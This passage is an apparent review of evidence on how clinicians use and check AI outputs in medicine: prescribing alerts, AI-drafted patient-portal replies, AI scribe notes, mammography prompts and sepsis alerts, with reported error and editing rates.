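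Acceptance rates can also be higher when alerts suggest a change that is easier to make. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied MedGuard, which flags drugs that don't match any diagnosis in the patient's record and suggests a diagnosis that would explain them. At a hospital in Taiwan, it raised alerts on only 2.28% of prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. But accepting an alert often meant adding the missing diagnosis and keeping the drug. For amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, all 92 accepted suggestions were to add a diagnosis of high blood pressure.

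Completing the record is useful, but it is not the same as preventing a prescribing error. A hurried doctor could add a diagnosis just to clear the alert. Liu and colleagues, some of whom work for MedGuard's maker, did not measure harm. Acceptance fell from 72% to 51% during the year. This could be a sign of fatigue, but new departments were also joining, and acceptance varied by department, from 0% in rheumatology to 97% in ophthalmology.

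Even relevant alerts are not always worth acting on. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) tested a system for pharmacists who review prescriptions. At one hospital, 78.4% of the system's 310 alerts were clinically relevant, but only 26.5% were useful. People can also mishandle good advice. In a Kenyan trial of language-model warnings, experts judged clinicians' responses justified in only 28.4% of the cases reviewed (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

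There is still little evidence that machine-learning filters reduce harm. Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies of AI-optimised alerts. Two had put the alerts into hospital practice, and none had tested its model at an outside hospital. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) states that the case for using machine learning to suppress alerts still rests on single-site studies.

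A simpler change has stronger evidence. Shao and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,700 doctors in India to see or not see a warning in the prescription form when two drugs had a major interaction. The warning required no response. Doctors who saw it prescribed 8.6% fewer interacting pairs, without seeing fewer patients or having more of them return. They gradually learned to avoid such pairs before any warning appeared, including some pairs the software had never flagged to them. The warnings could save about 134 lives a year, but that figure is a projection, and a few of the avoided combinations may have been justified.

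Of every 100 dangerous drug pairs that these doctors would have prescribed without the warnings, they still prescribed about 91. The override rate in a log of their responses would therefore be at least 91%, about as high as the rate for alerts that hospitals consider failures, even though the warnings made prescribing safer.

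## Which AI-drafted replies to patients get used, and which errors get through

Patients can write to their doctors and nurses through a patient portal, a secure messaging system linked to their medical record. Patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020, according to a study described in Olsen's *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (2026). Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with replies.

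*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how Epic's electronic health record software drafts replies. When a message arrives, the software classifies it as a general question or one about results, medications or paperwork. It then gives a language model the message, details from the patient's chart and instructions for that category. The clinician sees the draft beside the patient's message and can start with it or with a blank reply. Nothing goes to the patient until the clinician sends it.

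Most logs record a draft as used when the clinician clicks to start with it, even if the clinician then deletes every word. They don't record it as used when a clinician reads the draft, notices a point they had forgotten and includes it in a reply of their own.

### How often clinicians start with the draft

In the summer of 2023, 162 clinicians at Stanford tried AI drafts for five weeks and used 20% of them on average. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, found nearly the same rate among 75 professionals at a New York health system. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports a rate almost twice as high in a pilot across 13 specialties. The rate was higher still at Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues' hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. The rate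 was only 8% in a later Stanford sample analysed by Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*.

| Where and when | Whose replies | Measure of use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 162 clinicians | Started with draft, average of individual rates | 20% |
| Stanford, 2023 | The same clinicians | Started with draft, all replies together | 14% |
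| New York, 2023–24 | 75 professionals | Started with draft | 19.4% |
| 13 specialties, 2023–24 | 323 clinicians and support staff | Average utilization | 38% |
| Groningen, 2024 | 100 physicians | Started with draft | 58% |
| Groningen, 2024 | The same physicians | Kept at least 10% of the draft | 25% |
| Stanford, 2024–25 | Sample of 1,570 replies | Used draft | 8% |

Reported rates of draft use vary partly because they are defined differently. Stanford's 20% is an average across clinicians, so a clinician who answered ten messages counts as much as one who answered 500. Dividing the total number of drafts used by the number of replies with a draft available gives about 14%.

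The Groningen figure changes even more. Physicians started with the draft in 529 of 919 replies, but by one measure of word overlap, only 227 of the replies they sent matched it by 10% or more. Some physicians may have clicked the wrong button. But the 10% cutoff is crude. By another measure, the replies below it still had a median overlap of 58% with the draft, compared with 16% for replies that started blank. So probably between 25% and 58% of replies drew on the draft.

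How often drafts get used also depends on who is using them. In the Stanford pilot, primary care physicians and similar practitioners used 15% of their drafts, while clinical pharmacists in the same division used 44%. In Groningen, only people who had completed a training course got access, so they may have been unusually keen. They sent about nine replies each in 16 weeks, so they may also have still been trying the tool out. The later Stanford sample covered 11 specialties instead of the pilot's two divisions, which could explain why use was lower.

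In New York, use of AI-drafted replies rose from 12% to 20% as the team refined the model's instructions. The gains were clearest among physicians, who preferred short, neutral drafts, while support staff were more receptive to warm ones. The study had no comparison group, so part of the rise could come from people getting used to the tool. Higher use also doesn't necessarily mean that the drafts contained fewer mistakes.

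### Reading time, writing time and unanswered messages

Drafts save typing but add reading. In Groningen, physicians who kept at least 10% of the draft took 53 seconds to start their reply and another 74 to write it. Those who started blank took 34 seconds and 88 seconds. Total time was about the same, at 153 and 157 seconds. (These seem to be medians, which would explain why the stages don't add up to the totals.)

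The extra 19 seconds before starting would be enough to read a short draft, but hardly enough to check it against the patient's chart. Physicians could also have checked the draft while editing, so the timings don't show how carefully they read it.

In other studies, drafts saved doctors little or no time. At the University of California San Diego, 122 physicians took longer to read messages when they had drafts, spent as long as before replying and wrote longer replies (Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*). In the 13-specialty pilot, drafts saved support staff 23 seconds per message but clinicians only 3, even though clinicians used drafts more often than scheduling staff did. People may choose drafts for reasons other than speed. After the Stanford pilot, clinicians reported less mental effort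 and exhaustion, although their reply times had not changed. But fewer than half completed both surveys, and the pilot had no control group.

In New York, replies that started with the AI draft took a median of 331 seconds, versus 355 for those written from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply.

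The 19.4% is probably a share of the messages that people answered. If so, out of 500 messages with drafts, they would answer 100 and start about 19 of those replies with the draft, which is about 4% of all the drafts generated. At 24 seconds each, that would save about eight minutes. Spending just over a second on each of the 400 drafts for unanswered messages would use up that saving.

A larger study found a similar difference between used and unused drafts. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an analysis of 983,154 first replies at Columbia University Irving Medical Center, which introduced Epic's drafts in December 2024. Patients waited 8.6% longer for replies overall afterwards, but 29.5% less when the clinician used the draft. The draft probably doesn't account for all of the 29.5%, because clinicians may use drafts for easy messages that they would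 have answered quickly anyway.

The drafts did not reduce evening and weekend work at Columbia overall. Using a draft made an after-hours reply 3.67 percentage points less likely when patients asked about test results during the day, but 4.52 points more likely when patients wrote outside office hours, perhaps because having a draft makes it tempting to answer from home.

### Why clinicians discard acceptable drafts

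Clinicians often rate AI-written replies favorably when they don't have to send them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Kaur and colleagues in which AI replies scored higher than doctors' replies for empathy and readability, and about the same for relevance and accuracy. But *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that use was low in real pilots and that clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts.

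One reason may be that a reply can be perfectly good and still not be the one this clinician wants to send. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with replies written by clinicians from Dartmouth Health. Nobody edited the drafts. Instead, a language model trained for the task looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft. This gives three counts: M is the number of matching sentences, D is the number the clinician would have to delete from the draft, and A is the number they would have to add. The researchers combine these into a score:

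F1 = 2M / (2M + D + A)

If the draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two sentences match, then M = 2, D = 8 and A = 3, so the score is 4/15, or about 0.27. The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions about what clinicians usually include, scored 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians would make 26% fewer edits.

How much editing the draft saves depends on what it is compared with. If none of its ten sentences matched, the clinician would delete all ten and add five, making 15 changes. With two matches they make 11, which is 27% fewer. But a clinician with a useless draft can start blank with one click and write just the five sentences. Compared with that, editing the draft saves writing two sentences but requires deleting eight, so many clinicians would sensibly start blank.

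Another reason the score is too harsh is that it treats any difference from one person's reply as something to fix. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24. In practice, clinicians often accept wording they would not have chosen. The low score for human replies also means that many discarded drafts could have been acceptable, just as programmers reject correct code because they had planned to write something else.

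Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians need to edit less than 30% of the content (Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*).

Much of clinicians' editing is about scheduling rather than medicine. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of these edits by Poursoltan and colleagues. Edits to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were more frequent. A heavily edited draft may therefore have had only a scheduling error, such as the wrong clinic day.

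The Dartmouth comparison also found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without special training did so in 2%. Reviewers can more easily miss an absent question than a false statement. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft said the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

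### Errors in used and discarded drafts

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct field evidence on whether clinicians discard drafts that contain errors. They used an AI checker to look for errors in the original drafts for 1,570 messages that Stanford clinicians had answered between October 2024 and January 2025. They gave the checker the patient's message, information from the chart, and up to five similar messages with the replies clinicians had sent.

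| | Used drafts | Discarded drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 132 | 1,438 |
| Errors found by the checker | 36 | 989 |
| Errors per draft | 0.27 | 0.69 |

Clinicians discarded 92% of all drafts, and those drafts contained 96% of the errors. Discarding the same share at random would also have avoided most of the errors, so the 96% figure doesn't show that clinicians checked the drafts carefully.

A fairer test compares drafts with and without errors. The checker found at least one error in 307 drafts and none in the other 1,263. The flawed drafts averaged about 3.3 errors each. If the flawed drafts that clinicians used had the same average, clinicians used about 11 of the 307, or 4%, compared with 10% of the clean drafts. They therefore seem to have favoured better drafts. If discarding a draft counts as rejecting it, the catch rate would be about 96% and the false rejection rate about 90%.

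On 100 drafts that a physician also reviewed, the checker found 58% of the errors the physician had found, and the physician agreed with only 44% of the errors it reported. If its mistakes were random, they would have made the difference between used and discarded drafts look smaller than it was. Many of the errors it reported were also minor, such as a lack of empathy.

Clinicians seem to have been best at avoiding obvious faults. Incomplete answers, details from the wrong patient's chart and wrong names in the greeting were all less common in the drafts they used. A few subtler errors were slightly more common, such as not saying that the patient needed urgent care or what to do if symptoms got worse. Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern, but the evidence on the subtler errors is thin, because the largest increase, 1.1 percentage points, amounts to only one or two errors among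 132 drafts.

The study counts errors in the drafts, not in the messages patients received, so clinicians may have corrected some of the 36 errors before sending the replies.

### Four planted errors

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, concluded that clinicians need to review AI drafts before sending them, according to TechTarget. Biro and colleagues tested how well that review works in a 2025 simulation. The Medical Economics article and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* report the results.

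In one study, researchers asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, to a stomach bug.

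Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only five physicians flagged the draft about the child. One physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error in it. On average, the physicians caught about a third of the errors. That is higher than the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers who refused a planted dangerous command, but it is still low for mistakes like these.

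Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited that draft but left the error in. A manager who saw those edits in a log could easily take them as a sign of careful review.

The physicians nevertheless liked the drafts:

| Statement about the drafts | Physicians who agreed |
|---|---|
| Helpful | 95% |
| Trustworthy | 90% |
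| Reduced mental workload | 80% |
| Safe to use | 75% |
| Empathetic | 75% |
| Accurate | 70% |

Fifteen physicians considered the drafts safe, but at least 14 of them had just sent a patient a reply containing an error. They may not have known about the errors when they answered, but a doctor whose hospital asks for feedback on its AI tool may not know about such errors either.

### How far the simulation carries over

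Twenty physicians is a small group. If 13 miss an error, the share of similar physicians who would miss it could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The four planted errors also can't represent everything that can go wrong in a draft. A physician who knows the patient might notice a wrong reply more quickly and would have more reason to care. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained a serious planted error, and if such errors are rarer in practice, they may also be easier to miss.

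The simulation measured how well physicians catch errors in AI drafts. It doesn't show how many extra errors the drafts cause, because it had no group of physicians writing replies without AI. Some doctors might have given outdated vaccine advice or misjudged the child's symptoms even without a draft.

Another difference is that the physicians in the simulation were asked to work from the drafts, whereas clinicians in practice can start from a blank reply and usually do. Errors in discarded drafts never reach patients, so the simulation is best read as evidence about what happens after a clinician decides to keep a draft.

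### Why low use doesn't prove careful checking

Clinicians avoid some bad drafts, especially those with obvious faults, but they also discard many because they want a different style, length or content. In Groningen, physicians who started from a blank reply made that choice 19 seconds sooner than those who kept the draft, so many who started blank may not have read the draft closely. There is much less evidence that clinicians closely check the drafts they choose to use.

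Clinicians use few of the drafts, which currently limits how many errors reach patients. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the used drafts contained 36 errors. If clinicians missed two-thirds of these, as in the simulation, 24 would have reached patients, or about 1.5 per 100 replies. This is a rough illustration, because the errors planted in the simulation were more serious than many that the checker reported.

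Clinicians could use more of the drafts as models improve. Most of the field studies tested drafts from the GPT-4 era. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, compared with 4.27 for GPT-4.1's replies and 4.39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and the clinicians expected to edit the newer models' replies less. The researchers didn't measure editing time or establish that the replies were safe, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are now old too.

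If clinicians used 80% of drafts instead of 8% and still missed two-thirds of the errors in them, they would send patients about three times as many errors as before, even if the drafts they used averaged only a third as many errors as those used at Stanford.

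## How much clinicians edit AI-written visit notes before signing

An AI scribe uses speech recognition to transcribe a consultation. A language model then turns the transcript into a draft visit note, with sections such as the patient's history, the examination, and the assessment and plan. The clinician chooses which sections to use, edits them and signs the note.

Errors can enter when the visit is transcribed or when the note is written from the transcript. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, cite a test in which transcripts averaged 13.9 errors per note and 19.5% of these, or nearly three per note, carried over into the note. Some errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that wrote the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", meaning plant care. Other errors read like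 ordinary medical advice. Because a patient had talked about their cancer history, a cardiology draft at the same clinic advised continuing chemotherapy, an error the clinic caught.

A clinician who signs a note adopts it as their own account of the visit. According to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, precedent makes clinicians responsible for what goes into the record, although many lack the time and training to fact-check it. There is also no established standard for recording how a note was written, so a later reader may be unable to tell which words came from the AI.

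### Errors and edits in one pilot

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports errors and edits from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians who volunteered for the pilot used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They checked 356 of their own drafts for four kinds of error and rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected.

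| Error in the draft | Share of notes | Share of notes with a serious case (4 or 5 out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Accidental inclusion (such as a remark credited to the wrong person) | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Any of these | about 32% | 5.3% |

One serious error was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the physician's plan. If 5.3% of all the pilot's drafts had an error this serious, that would be about 400 drafts.

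The scribe's vendor supplied the editing figures, but technical problems limited the note-level data to 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

British GPs also differ widely in how much they correct. In a survey of 141 who use AI scribes, *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 41% of them correct nearly all of the documentation, while 16% correct a tenth of it or less.

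The vendor's measure is a form of edit distance, relative to the length of the final note. Added words count as changes, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the physician changed much of what the AI wrote. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, the median draft had 168 words, and clinicians added a median of 50 words and deleted none. A note with those figures would count as 23% changed (50 out of 218), although the clinician kept every word of the draft.

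### Whether the edits reached the errors

The Davis figures don't show whether physicians fixed the errors. Physicians edited 85% of the notes in one sample, and 32% of the notes in a different sample contained an error. If the samples were independent, only about 45 notes would be in both, and Taylor doesn't report whether physicians edited the notes with errors more than the others.

If both sets of figures hold for all the notes, the unedited 14.9% could include anywhere from none to nearly half of the flawed notes. It could include every note with a serious error, because those make up only 5.3%. If editing was also unrelated to errors, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have contained a serious error and received no edits.

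A physician can edit a note without fixing its errors. In the simulation with errors planted in draft replies, for each flawed draft, at least a fifth of physicians edited the text but left the error in. As with translations, the amount of editing is a poor guide to how many errors it removed.

The three ear, nose and throat specialists at Davis reported no errors in the 26 drafts they evaluated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data, compared with 8.3% for family doctors and 9.5% for internists. The group is small, and its members may have rated the drafts leniently. Still, their figures suggest that physicians can rewrite much of a note for reasons that have little to do with errors.

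The evaluated notes also probably don't represent the rest. The physicians were early adopters, and most evaluated fewer than the 20 notes requested. Completing a survey about errors probably made them read more carefully than usual. The error rate could still be too low, because it includes only errors the physicians noticed, and they typically evaluated the notes about four hours after the visit. Omissions are particularly easy to miss, since the physician has to remember what the note should have said.

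### How the error rate depends on the reviewer

An audit of three commercial scribes found almost the same overall error rate. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave the scribes recorded and scripted consultations that involved no real patients. AI models searched the resulting 565 notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

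The agreement with Davis may be partly a coincidence, because the audit's result depended heavily on how strict the review was. The reviewing model confirmed 9.3% of a sample of possible errors under strict instructions and 79.0% of the same sample under lenient ones. The share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

The strict standard may have excluded real errors. A physician who checked a sample of the results without knowing the models' verdicts agreed with 20 of the 21 confirmed errors, but also judged all nine of the rejected ones to be real. The choice of standard also affects the measured catch rate, because a clinician who leaves out a trivial remark has missed an error under some standards but not others.

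### Why clinicians say they edit

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Their reasons fell into four groups:

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| To make the note more professional and quicker to read | 26 |
| To add missing details or make the note fit the specialty | 25 |
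| To meet billing, legal and evidence requirements | 25 |
| To correct factual, transcription and attribution errors | 17 |

Correcting errors was the least common reason for editing, although some errors were alarming. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Another included a chemotherapy order for a different patient because a nurse had come into the room to discuss it.

The counts show how many clinicians mentioned each reason, not how often they edited for it. The groups also overlap with the error types at Davis, where missing information counted as an error. Most participants frequently used the scribe, and the interviewers showed them examples of common edits, which may have prompted some answers.

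Clinicians would have made many of these edits even if the AI had transcribed the visit perfectly. A surgeon needed the note to state how many weeks of physical therapy the patient had tried, because the insurer required it before approving an operation. Other edits replaced the patient's words with medical terms, such as "melena" for black stool. Such changes can be important even when the AI made no mistake.

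### Changes of fact and changes of wording

The signed notes give a different impression from the interviews. For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), the Irvine researchers compared drafts with final versions in 200 edited notes from 73 clinicians. They divided the changes into 713 edits, each covering one or more sentences, and labelled what had changed. Tests, procedures and other orders were involved in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only 11.6% involved terminology and 7.2% involved style. (An edit could have several labels.)

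Most edits therefore changed clinical content, but they did not necessarily correct errors. Changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" adds a detail to a statement that may already have been true. The researchers classed a change from "due to" to "likely due to" as style, although it could correct a draft that presented a suspicion as a diagnosis. They had no recordings to compare with the notes and did not check whether either version was right, so the study cannot show which edits corrected errors, which only added information, and which introduced new mistakes.

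A larger comparison suggests that clinicians rarely edit AI drafts by simply swapping everyday terms for clinical ones. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, examined 71,173 note sections from Irvine. Everyday health terms fell by 28.1% between the draft and final versions, and clinical terms fell by 29.1%. When an everyday term such as "high blood pressure" disappeared, its listed clinical equivalent ("hypertension") appeared instead only about 1% of the time.

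Much of the text that clinicians cut from AI drafts may come from whole sections they chose not to use. In the Irvine data that Zhou and colleagues examined for stigmatizing language, the final text was blank for 32,034 of 98,331 drafted sections, or about a third. The average length of the remaining sections hardly changed, from 205 words to 210. An edit rate based only on the sections clinicians kept would miss the discarded ones, which may have been wrong or just unnecessary.

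Clinicians also change wording out of legal caution. One clinician in the interviews had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the diagnosis turned out differently. Others restored a "possibly" that they had said aloud but the AI had left out. Comparing drafts with final notes does not show which edits protect the doctor and which correct the note.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, found that clinicians added uncertain language more often than they removed it, adding 10,381 hedging terms to the sentences they revised and removing 6,990. But the revised passages also became 43% longer. By the study's averages, hedging rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 terms per 100 words, so most of the increase came from the added length. The list of hedging terms was also very broad,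 including "or" and "if".

Edits don't always improve a note. The share of sections containing a term from a list of stigmatizing language rose from 21.4% in the drafts to 24.0% in the final versions. The increase is probably less serious than it sounds, because the term clinicians added most often was "states", which may just introduce what the patient said. They also added "unreliable" and "poor historian", but much less often.

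### Errors that reach the signed note

Few studies track whether a known error in an AI draft remains in the signed note. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* did so for a related tool. In 50 AI drafts, the researchers found one invented statement, about a splint and dressing the patient never received. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One error is far too few to estimate how often physicians catch such errors.

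The same audit found six omissions. The physicians had also written 36 notes for those cases without AI, and 21 of those notes left out the same item. Some omissions therefore reflect what doctors normally consider unimportant.

Hospitals can't rely on clinicians' feedback to find the errors that remain. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 50,123 visits at a large US hospital system. Clinicians left written feedback on 467 of them, or 0.93%, and 415 of the 470 physicians left none. If serious errors were as common as in the Davis pilot, more than 2,600 of the drafts from these visits would have contained one. Some clinicians probably corrected errors without reporting them, and others may not have noticed them.

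An error that a clinician misses can spread once the note is signed. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that other clinicians may copy the note into later ones, and that billing codes and other AI tools may draw on it. They recommend that studies track errors from the visit through the draft and signed note to later documents.

### Editing as clinicians gain experience

*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, 2026), the largest study of whether clinicians edit less as they get used to a scribe, found almost no change. A decline would have been plausible, because clinicians might learn to speak in a way that produces better drafts or might stop checking. The study analysed notes that clinicians at the Swedish health care provider Capio created between April 2024 and October 2025.

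| | First two months of use | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Notes without recorded edits | 42.4% | 41.2% |
| Median editing time, edited notes only | 84.0 seconds | 84.5 seconds |

The unedited share in the Swedish data is much higher than the 14.9% at Davis, but the two aren't comparable because the Swedish data cover only edits made inside the scribe program. The researchers couldn't tell whether a clinician had accepted an unedited draft, corrected it later in the patient's record, or thrown it away. The full counts put the unedited share at about 37%, so the figures in the table must cover a somewhat different set of notes.

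The stable averages are weak evidence that clinicians stayed equally careful. Clinicians who stopped using the scribe contributed few or no later notes, and users received about five hours of training, which may have set their habits early. Some of the study's authors work for the scribe's maker, but the person who did the statistical analysis does not.

Taylor recommends that hospitals track how many notes are heavily edited or left unedited, to detect changes in physicians' vigilance. A sudden change would be worth investigating, but better drafts would also reduce editing. If a new version cut the share of drafts with errors from 40% to 20%, clinicians who fixed every error and changed nothing else would leave 80% of notes unedited instead of 60%. The edit rate could also stay steady while more errors got through, if clinicians stopped checking facts but kept polishing the wording. The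 Davis health system is now looking into how the vendor's editing figures relate to physicians' own ratings of the drafts.

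## How clinicians respond to AI findings in screening and diagnosis

Some AI systems assess patients instead of drafting text. They may mark a mammogram as suspicious, warn of a possible dangerous infection, or flag a diagnosis as possibly wrong. A biopsy, a laboratory test or a panel of experts can later show whether the clinician or the AI was right. But patients usually get these tests only if someone acts on the AI's finding, which leaves much less evidence on whether the findings clinicians dismissed were correct.

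### Second looks at mammograms

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the scan with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of AI at 12 of the programme's sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one radiologist used the AI software for 260,739 of the 461,818 women in the study.

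The software, made by the German company Vara, tags scans that it classifies as clearly normal, and radiologists can see the tag before they read the scan. It also has a "safety net" for the scans it rates most suspicious. Radiologists first read these without help. If they call the scan normal, the software marks the suspicious area and prompts them to reconsider.

| Stage | Women | Share of prompts shown |
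|---|---|---|
| AI considered the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw the prompt | 2,233 | 100% |
| Radiologist changed their assessment | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 | 24% |
| Cancer found | 204 | 9% |

Radiologists changed their minds after 48% of the prompts they saw. They did so for only 27% of all 3,959 scans the AI rated highly suspicious, but they saw no prompt for 1,726 of those scans, presumably in most cases because they had already called the scan suspicious.

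The accepted prompts were valuable. Of the women recalled after one, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all those recalled in the AI group. The 204 cancers found this way were about an eighth of all those found in that group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them. That is probably true of most, though the other radiologist might have flagged some of the scans independently. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become invasive, so some of these women may have had treatment they didn't need.

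After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. This comparison is less reliable than the count of accepted prompts, because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. The researchers, some of whom work for Vara, had to change their analysis plan to correct for this.

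### The prompts that radiologists dismissed

Radiologists dismissed 1,156 AI prompts, and nobody yet knows how many of the women concerned had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

How good the radiologists' decisions look will depend heavily on how many of the women whose prompts they rejected had cancer. If none did, the radiologists rejected no correct prompts. If one in 20 did, they rejected about 58 correct prompts and accepted 204, so they rejected 22% of the correct prompts. If cancer was as common as among the accepted prompts (19%), they rejected 52% of the correct prompts and did no better than chance at choosing which prompts to accept. In each case, they would have rejected between 52% and 57% of the wrong prompts.

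A Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that radiologists may be too reluctant to act on an AI's suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports what happened when only one reader had flagged a scan and a group of radiologists then discussed it:

| Who flagged the scan | Women recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|
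| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |

The last column is the product of the other two. Radiologists recalled women a third as often when only the AI had flagged the scan, yet found twice as many cancers per flag. Recalling more of these women might have revealed more cancers, but the averages don't prove it. The radiologists may have picked out the few AI flags with a visible sign of cancer and correctly dismissed the rest. Answering this question also depends on follow-up.

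MASAI, a randomised trial with 105,915 women, provides better evidence on whether AI support reduces later cancers. It measured interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of invasive interval cancers was 16% lower with AI. This suggests that at least some of the extra cancers found with AI would have caused problems later. It doesn't show whether the German radiologists dismissed the right prompts, because MASAI used a different AI system, which sorted scans for reading by one or two radiologists.

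### Sepsis alerts and survival

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, monitors patients' records for signs of sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on its use at five hospitals, where it raised 31,591 alerts over two years. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, most within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

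Clinicians rejected most of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, but they seldom ignored an alert. Many other hospital alerts are rejected and ignored much more often. TREWS may do better partly because its developers, following clinicians' advice, set it to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. This probably avoided many false alarms but shortened the warning time somewhat.

The 38% depends on clinicians' judgments, so it isn't an independent measure of how often TREWS was right. If a clinician wrongly decided that a patient didn't have sepsis, the alert would count as a false alarm. TREWS also missed about 18% of sepsis cases, which don't appear in a log of responses to alerts.

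The best-known result about TREWS, reported in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, is that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that mortality was 18.2% lower when clinicians responded promptly. Together, these figures imply that about 15% of patients died after a prompt response and about 18% after a slow one.

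Both reviews attribute this to responding promptly, but nobody randomly assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. Clinicians may recognise a typical case of sepsis at once and take longer to diagnose it in a patient with several illnesses, who is more likely to die anyway.

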